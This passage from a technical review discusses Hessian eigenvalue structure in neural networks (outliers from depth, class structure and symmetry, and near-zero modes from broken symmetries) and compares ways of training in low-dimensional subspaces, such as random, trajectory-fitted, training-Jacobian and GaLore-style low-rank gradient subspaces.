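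A classifier that separates C classes needs r to be about C or C − 1, so if the steep group has r² members, it should have 100 or 81 with ten classes. Lowell's counts of eigenvalues near the stability limit followed C − 1 instead.

The count agrees with the C² equal outliers that Garrod and Keating derived for a collapsed network with squared loss. Their outlier directions are also the ones that pass through every layer. The explanations based on depth and class structure may therefore describe the same directions, with the classes setting how many there are and the depth setting how much larger their eigenvalues are than the rest. Softmax could then make C of the C² directions steeper than the others, as it does in the class-based calculations.

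Depth can't be the whole explanation. The factor L comes from adding up the layers, so in this model all the non-zero eigenvalues of a single layer's Hessian block are equal. But Wu and colleagues found a gap after about C eigenvalues in such blocks.

### Near-zero eigenvalues from broken symmetries

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) identifies the flat directions rather than only counting them. In a linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix, and the second by that matrix's inverse, leaves the output unchanged. This gives N² flat directions and leaves NC curved ones.

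Most of these symmetries fail once the hidden units are ReLUs. To follow what happens to the zeros, they used a unit that outputs z when its input z is positive and (1 − ε)z when it is negative, so that ε = 0 is a linear unit and ε = 1 a ReLU. The same function is

(1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|.

Along a symmetry direction, the linear part of the output stays constant and only the absolute-value part changes. That change is proportional to ε, so the curvature is proportional to ε². The resulting small eigenvalues are called pseudo-Goldstone modes, after a similar effect in physics.

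Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a network with N = 20 and C = 3, at weights that fit a target exactly, with Gaussian inputs. The linear version had 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 others. As ε rose to 1, almost all the lifted eigenvalues kept growing like ε² and stayed small. Twenty remained exactly zero, because doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weights still leaves the network's output unchanged. Three others became large, which Kühn and Rosenow attribute to the large average gradients that ReLU units produce.

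The description of the symmetries as "weakly" broken needs some care. In this model the Hessian is (1 − ε/2)² times its linear version plus (ε/2)² times an absolute-value version, so the two parts have equal weight at ε = 1. The ε² law therefore doesn't guarantee that the eigenvalues of a real ReLU network are small. Better evidence for the description is that the eigenvectors of the small eigenvalues still lay almost entirely in the linear network's symmetry subspace, while the leading eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside it.

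Their larger test used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 parameters, which reached 53% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They whitened the 100 input directions with the most variance and kept the variance of the rest much lower. A linear network with the same weights then has about 100 × 9 = 900 strongly curved directions, since softmax removes one of the ten outputs. The top 900 eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat subspace, although the nine outliers at the top overlapped with it somewhat more.

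A random vector would have 99.8% of its squared length in that subspace, so the near-total overlap of the bulk eigenvectors means little by itself. It is more striking that the leading 900 eigenvectors do not overlap with the subspace. The sharp change at 900 became gradual when the inputs kept their original variances. About 27,000 of the flat directions in the comparison also came from input directions with little variance rather than from symmetry.

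In a small convolutional network without activation functions, the symmetry was broken at the edges of the input instead. The 11 flattest eigenvectors still lay close to the 11 symmetry directions of the network with unbroken symmetry.

### Outliers from a nearby symmetric network

Symmetry can also explain groups of eigenvalues well above zero. For example, a matrix that stays the same when any two of three classes are swapped might have 3 in every diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 5, 2 and 2. The 2 must repeat because the symmetry makes the matrix scale every direction that contrasts the classes by the same factor. If the classes differ slightly and the diagonal becomes 2.8, 3 and 3.2, the eigenvalues are about 5.01, 2.11 and 1.88. With k classes, the repeated eigenvalue has k − 1 copies, which also separate when the classes differ slightly.

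Arjevani (2026) builds a general theory on this idea. The paper takes its main title, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, from the 2016 study by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, and analyses similar networks, with three layers and clustered data. For k clusters with random centres, Arjevani replaces the centres with the nearest set of perpendicular ones. In this symmetric version, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero, and one of them has multiplicity k − 1. Returning to the original centres splits that eigenvalue into k − 1 separate outliers.

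The Hessian can be symmetric even if the trained weights do not look symmetric. With two clusters centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data unchanged. If the first layer treats both coordinates alike, a small change to its weights on one coordinate affects the average loss just as the same change on the other does. The Hessian is then also unchanged by the swap, whatever the second layer's weights are. In the smallest network of this kind, with 18 parameters, 12 eigenvalues are zero. Without the last layer's biases, the other six form three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, and the pair with the largest eigenvalues becomes the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun saw.

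The theory also covers a regression problem with no classes. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is the sum of the positive ones. The network has a single output, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. With ten inputs and 231 parameters, 120 eigenvalues are zero and the other 111 take at most ten different values. This is a good argument against tying the number of outliers to the number of outputs in general, but it doesn't undermine the class-based explanation for classifiers, because the interchangeable inputs take the place of the classes.

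The eigenvalues repeat exactly only when the measure of distance in parameter space respects the symmetry. With ordinary distance, each group of eigenvalues can spread out. Arjevani showed this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST with squared loss, using the weights of only the last one or two layers. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands under a symmetric measure of distance and looser clusters under the ordinary one. He also analysed a stripped-down AlexNet with one channel per convolutional layer on the regression problem. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, he measured how interchangeable the classes became in later layers rather than the Hessian.

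Symmetry determines how many eigenvalues form a group, but showing that they are large requires a separate calculation. The symmetry argument is also most convincing when the classes are nearly interchangeable. In the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps studied, the largest clear outlier was 40 times the smallest. Even allowing for their coarse measurement, that range is hard to explain as a small splitting of one repeated eigenvalue.

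### Unequal classes and uneven inputs

The depth result assumes equal singular values, and the symmetry argument assumes similar classes. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived formulas for linear networks without these assumptions. (This is a different Singh.) Suppose that the inputs are whitened with variance 1 and that all the layers share the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Each pair (i, j) then gives G an eigenvalue

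λᵢⱼ = σᵢ^(2L−2) + σᵢ^(2L−4)σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2L−2),

with one term for each layer. If the two singular values are equal, the sum is L equal terms. If one is zero, a single term remains. The two groups in *Depth, Not Data* are these two cases. For inputs that are not whitened, the formula gives only upper bounds.

The paper also concludes that at most q² eigenvalues are non-zero, where q is again the smallest width. This count omits the pairs with one zero singular value. For the networks in the first table, q² is 100, but G has rank 7,840.

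For a network that fits its labels exactly, σᵢ^(2L) is the share of the examples that belong to class i. The sharpness is therefore

L × (share of the largest class)^(1 − 1/L).

With four layers, raising the largest class from 10% to 50% of the data raises the sharpness from 0.71 to 2.38. The same formulas show what imbalance does to the gap that depth creates. These are the eigenvalues for three layers and two classes:

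| Class shares | Pairs of non-zero singular values | Pairs with one zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.89, 1.89, 1.89, 1.89 | 0.63 |
| 90% and 10% | 2.80, 1.60, 1.60, 0.65 | 0.93 and 0.22 |

In the unbalanced case the groups overlap, since 0.65 is below 0.93. With three layers, they overlap when the largest class is more than about 5.2 times the size of the smallest. Token frequencies in text differ by far more than that, so depth alone would not produce a clean gap in a language model.

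Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto tested the link between sharpness and class shares in four-layer networks, using 5,000 images at a time from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With whitened images, sharpness rose with the share of the largest class. This also held when the layers started with different singular values, and the results with tanh units were similar. With the original images, sharpness did not vary consistently with the class share.

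The effect of depth was also weaker with ordinary images than with whitened inputs. When layers have matching singular values, the sharpness provably lies between a lower limit and L times that limit. It was at the top of this range with whitened inputs, but near the bottom, where the factor of L is absent, with the original images. This test used a two-layer linear network, so L was only 2, but it suggests that the factor of L depends on the same whitening that makes the proofs possible.

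In the linear formulas, sharpness also doesn't depend on the number of training images, whereas the peak sharpness that Lowell measured in ReLU networks does. This may be because a linear network can't memorise individual images.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Several of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the spectrum. Kühn and Rosenow explain the near-zero bulk and leave the outliers to average gradients. That agrees with Papyan's knockouts, in which removing the class means removed the outliers but not the main bulk. Where the explanations compete, changing one factor at a time can separate them:

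| Factor changed | What the result would distinguish | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | about C outliers (class means or symmetry) from about C² (depth) | Lowell's counts favour C − 1 |
| Number of layers | a gap proportional to depth from one set by the data | synthetic data only, in linear and tanh networks |
| Class sizes | interchangeable classes from classes with unequal curvature | whitened images, in linear and tanh networks |
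| Labels | structure in the data from the architecture alone | random labels removed the gap in single layers, but not in the whole Hessian |

Random labels leave the depth unchanged and make the classes interchangeable on average, so neither depth nor symmetry clearly explains why the gap vanished within single layers, as Wu and colleagues found. Depth could contribute to the large eigenvalues that Gur-Ari and colleagues still found in the whole Hessian, because its effect appears only when the layers are combined. A direct test would be to train classifiers of different depths on the same images and compare the ratio of the outliers to the next group, but nobody has yet reported one.

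The symmetry explanation of the bulk also helps explain how Bulk-SGD makes progress in the projection experiments. In a linear network the gradient has no component along the symmetry directions, so the progress would have to come from other directions. Bulk-SGD removes only about ten directions. In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network, that would leave nearly 900 others with substantial curvature, along which the network's outputs can still change. Learning could take place along these 900 even if the other 410,000 directions contributed almost nothing.

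## Other meanings of training in a small subspace

Dom-SGD, which confines every update to the Hessian's top subspace, makes almost no progress in about ten dimensions. Yet other researchers have trained image classifiers well in 15 or 40 dimensions, and fine-tuned a language model by adjusting 13 numbers. These results are compatible because they concern different subspaces:

| Subspace | Where its directions come from | Fixed or moving |
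|---|---|---|
| Hessian's top subspace | steepest directions at the current parameters | recomputed at every step in Dom-SGD |
| Random subspace | a random draw before training | fixed |
| Trajectory subspace | the path of an earlier training run | fixed |
| Subspaces of the training Jacobian | the effect of the initial parameters on the final ones | fixed |
| Gradient subspace of a layer | a recent gradient of one weight matrix | replaced every few hundred steps |

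### Random subspaces fixed at the start

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted a network's P parameters to

θ = θ₀ + Az,

where θ₀ is the random starting point and A is a fixed random matrix with d columns. Training changes only the d numbers in z. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of an ordinary one, and called this value of d the intrinsic dimension.

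| Data | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | convolutional (LeNet) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional (LeNet) | 62,006 | 2,900 |

The 90% threshold is lenient. On CIFAR-10, it corresponds to an accuracy of only about 50%. The dimension needed to match ordinary training fully varied widely and was sometimes close to P. (For random labels, the threshold refers to training accuracy.)

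The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent conditions that a solution must meet. Suppose a problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the only requirement is that each group adds up to a given value. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and a random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly contains one. In 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of parameters varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra parameters therefore seem mostly to enlarge the set of solutions without adding conditions.

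In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the solution set with probability one. Under this definition, any bounded solution set has intrinsic dimension P, because a random plane of lower dimension can miss it. They therefore suggest allowing near-solutions or a small chance of failure, which is closer to what the experiments measure. Both definitions depend on the shape of the whole solution set, while the Hessian describes the loss only near one point.

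### Why random directions can be enough

A random 750-dimensional subspace of the MNIST network's parameter space contains only about 0.4% of the squared length of any given Hessian eigenvector. Training within the subspace can still correct an error along that eigenvector, but it must move about 16 times as far as it would by moving directly along the eigenvector. The extra movement is in other directions, and it raises the loss only slightly if the loss is nearly flat in those directions.

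Take the earlier example of ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001. If the parameters start at distance 1 from the minimum along each steep direction and at the minimum along all the others, the loss is 50. The lowest loss in a random subspace is then, on average, about:

| Random dimensions | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

Training in the ten-dimensional top subspace would reach zero loss here. Training in ten random dimensions would also reach zero loss if the million small eigenvalues were exactly zero. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the whole spectrum and the target loss, so an intrinsic dimension of 750 doesn't mean the network has 750 steep directions.

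Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, bounded the dimension a random subspace needs to reach low loss when the loss is quadratic. The bound depends on the Hessian's eigenvalues and the distance from the starting point to the minimum. For other losses, they showed that the required dimension depends on how wide the low-loss region looks from the starting point. In their experiments, the probability of reaching low loss rose sharply from 0 to 1 as the dimension increased. Taking 4 to 16 ordinary training steps before fixing the random subspace lowered the dimension needed for high accuracy, as expected if the low-loss region looks wider from closer up.

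A pretrained language model starts much closer to a solution, so it may need very few dimensions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training 13 numbers. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the method factorises each frozen weight matrix as W ≈ UΣVᵀ and adds the update

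ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The P's are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the v's. The subspace is partly random and partly based on what the model has already learned. The result also depends on the training signal. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning and found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Thirteen dimensions were enough to adjust this model's existing abilities, which is a much smaller task than training it from scratch.

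Random subspaces can succeed where Dom-SGD fails because they overlap slightly with every direction, including flat ones. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether the top subspace is useful.

### Subspaces fitted to an earlier run

Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, needed far fewer dimensions because they chose the subspace using an earlier training run:

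1. Train the network normally and save its parameters at regular intervals, usually once per epoch.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the d directions in which the saved parameters vary most.
3. Return to the original starting point and train again, moving only along those directions.

| Network and data | Dimensions | Epochs sampled | Test accuracy in the subspace | Ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
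| ResNet8, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 30 | 85.2% | 83.8% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 40 | 100 | 70.2% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 40 | 100 | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 120 | 60 | 69.7% | 69.8% |

By comparison, a fixed random subspace of 7,982 dimensions gave the ResNet8 an accuracy of only 58.4%.

Finding the 15 directions requires training the ResNet8 first, so their number doesn't measure how much the network has to learn. A computer can regenerate a random subspace from a single seed, but these directions consist of about 1.2 million numbers computed from an earlier run. In the extreme case, the line from a finished run's initial weights to its final weights is a one-dimensional subspace that contains a solution.

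The method can still save time, because having so few variables makes it practical to use an optimiser that estimates curvature. Li, Tan and colleagues cut total training time by about 30% this way. Sampling the first run took more than 80% of the reduced time.

The second run also found better solutions than any the first had reached during sampling. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the DenseNet121 had 64.6% accuracy, while training in the subspace fitted to those epochs reached 76.3%. Ordinary training made a similar jump after a learning-rate cut at epoch 150. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the saved parameters lie on different hillsides in the river-valley picture and the subspace includes lower points between them.

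Principal component analysis alone is weak evidence that training is low-dimensional. In the ResNet8 run, five components contained over 90% of the variance. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that even a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in a few components. The k-th component's share is proportional to 1/k², so the first five contain about 89%. The retraining results are better evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a subspace fitted to a random walk to contain a good classifier.

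Li, Tan and colleagues cite the gradient alignment found by Gur-Ari and colleagues as support, but a trajectory subspace follows accumulated movement, which can differ in direction from the gradient. In the earlier 100-step run at the stability limit of the two-parameter valley, the gradient lay almost entirely along the steep a-axis, but the flat b-axis accounted for about 86% of the path's variance. Saving the parameters only every tenth step makes a appear constant, because it returns to the same value every second step. A trajectory subspace may therefore lie mostly in the Hessian's bulk.

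### The training Jacobian and its bulk

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, studied the training Jacobian, the P × P matrix of derivatives of a network's final parameters with respect to its initial ones. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks small changes to the initial parameters in different directions.

On a fixed quadratic loss, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η multiply a displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. The map from initial to final parameters therefore has a singular value of 1 along a direction with zero curvature and above 1 along a direction with negative curvature. In the two-parameter valley, 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 give singular values of 0 for the steep direction and 0.37 for the flatter one.

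Belrose and Scherlis computed the whole matrix for a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of digits. They divided its singular values into three regions without sharp boundaries:

- about 500 above 1, which they call chaotic
- about 3,000 extremely close to 1, which they call the bulk
- about 750 below 1, which they call stable

They then trained the network in fixed subspaces built from these directions. Training in the bulk made no progress unless they enlarged it to around 4,000 directions, which brings in many from the other regions. Training in the complement of the bulk worked about as well as unrestricted training. Around 300 stable directions or 1,000 chaotic ones were also enough.

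"Bulk" has a different meaning here than in Song and colleagues' work on Bulk-SGD, whose finding seems to be the opposite of this one. Bulk-SGD trains in the Hessian's bulk, which in a network of this size with ten classes would have 4,800 dimensions, all but the ten steepest. The Jacobian's bulk leaves out about 1,800 dimensions, and Bulk-SGD can use nearly all of them.

Changes along the Jacobian's bulk had almost no effect on predictions for test digits, but they did affect predictions for images of random noise. For example, training never changes a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every digit, and that weight matters only for images where the pixel is not blank. The bulk was similar for different random starts and for shuffled labels, but it nearly disappeared when the training images were noise.

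The connection to the Hessian's top subspace is indirect. The quadratic example suggests that steep directions belong to the stable region, but the Hessian changes during training, and Belrose and Scherlis did not compare the two sets of directions. They also found that most singular values were close to one in a LeNet with 61,706 parameters. Computing those values took hundreds of CPU-days, and they did not obtain the singular vectors needed to repeat the subspace experiments.

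### Low-rank gradients within layers

The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, so it has a rank, but this is a different property from the rank of the Hessian. The gradient of a whole network is always a single direction in parameter space, whatever the ranks of the gradients for its individual weight matrices.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, use low-rank gradients to save memory. Adam normally stores two running averages for every parameter. For an m × n weight matrix with m ≤ n, GaLore reduces this as follows:

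1. Every 200 steps or so, compute the singular vectors of the current gradient matrix G and put the leading r left ones in a matrix Q.
2. At each step, project the gradient to the smaller matrix QᵀG.
3. Run Adam on this r × n matrix, then multiply the result by Q to get an update for the full weight matrix.

With r = 512, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix requires about 3.1 million stored numbers, including Q, instead of 8.4 million. The projected gradient still has about 1 million entries, a quarter of the original number, so "rank 512" doesn't mean 512 dimensions of parameter space.

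Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch on web text and compared GaLore with two methods that constrain the weights. LoRA freezes the initial weights and learns a low-rank addition, and the other method makes the whole weight matrix low-rank. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

| Method | 60 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
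|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 34.06 | 15.56 |
| GaLore | 34.88 | 15.64 |
| LoRA | 34.99 | 19.21 |
| Low-rank weights | 78.18 | 142.53 |

In a single comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 14.65 with GaLore and 14.61 with Adam. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) stresses that GaLore, unlike LoRA, still updates the full weight matrix and uses low rank only to save memory.

Zhao and colleagues cite Gur-Ari and colleagues as evidence that learning occurs in a low-dimensional subspace, but the proof by Zhao and colleagues describes almost the opposite behaviour. It assumes that a layer's gradient depends linearly on its weights, with fixed coefficients. Gradient descent then shrinks the steep components of the gradient fastest, leaving only the flattest ones, so the gradient becomes low-rank. Song and colleagues observed something similar in full-batch runs at small learning rates, where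 the gradient's alignment with the top subspace fell to near zero.

Later work found that much of the gradient can lie outside the chosen subspace. *Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's weaker performance to losing this part of the gradient, and adds it back. Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla (2025), in *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training*, measured the share of the gradient inside the subspace for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This share fell during training in nearly all types of layer. It settled at 70% to 80% with rank 1,024 and at 40% to 50% with rank 256.

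Rajabi and colleagues call these figures shares of energy, but their formula uses lengths, not squared lengths. The shares of squared length are only about 49% to 64% at rank 1,024 and 16% to 25% at rank 256. If the matrices' smaller side is 2,048, as in Zhao and colleagues' model of this size, a random subspace would keep about 71% of the length at rank 1,024 and 35% at rank 256, so the chosen subspaces were not much better than random ones. The share can fall because the gradient's rank rises or because the gradient turns away from a subspace chosen earlier, and this measurement can't distinguish between these causes.

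Rajabi and colleagues also found that random subspaces matched or beat those based on singular vectors when they transferred Adam's running averages to each new subspace and added back a rescaled version of the discarded gradient. After 10,000 steps, their two random methods had losses of 3.86 and 3.87, compared with 4.10 for ordinary Adam and 6.17 for GaLore. GaLore did much worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' longer runs, so the size of its disadvantage probably depends on the training set-up.

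### How small moving subspaces add up

Alternating between horizontal and vertical steps can reach any point in a plane, although each step is one-dimensional. In the same way, GaLore's total change to a weight matrix is a sum

ΔW = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃ + …,

with one term for each subspace. Each term has rank at most r, but the rank of the sum can be as large as the ranks of the terms added together. With r = 512 and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, four subspaces with no directions in common can produce a change of full rank. At 200 steps each, that takes 800 steps. If half of each new subspace repeats earlier directions, it takes seven subspaces. With one fixed subspace, the change would never exceed rank 512.

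Experiments confirm that changing the subspace during training lowers the loss. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, one of Rajabi and colleagues' random methods reached a loss of 3.86 when the subspace changed every 100 steps, 4.68 when it changed every 2,000, and 5.06 when it never changed. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists the mechanics of these subspace updates as an open question.

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, tested the same idea on whole networks. They compared a fixed random subspace of 250 dimensions with a new one at every step:

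| Network and data | Fixed subspace | New subspace at every step | Ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 80.0% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 37.2% | 54.6% | 81.4% |

The projection of a gradient g onto a random d-dimensional subspace averages (d/P)g over many draws. Training that keeps redrawing the subspace therefore follows the full gradient on average, but with smaller steps and more noise. In *Optimal Low-Rank Stochastic Gradient Estimation for LLM Training*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) choose the distribution of random projections to minimise the error in the gradient estimate. In language models with 20 million to 100 million parameters, their projections gave lower losses than ordinary Gaussian ones.

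Dom-SGD also recomputes its subspace at every step, so its updates could in principle span many dimensions over a long run. But the top subspace changes slowly, and successive steps along steep directions often cancel. At each step, Dom-SGD leaves out whichever directions are flat at the time, while a redrawn random subspace includes part of them.
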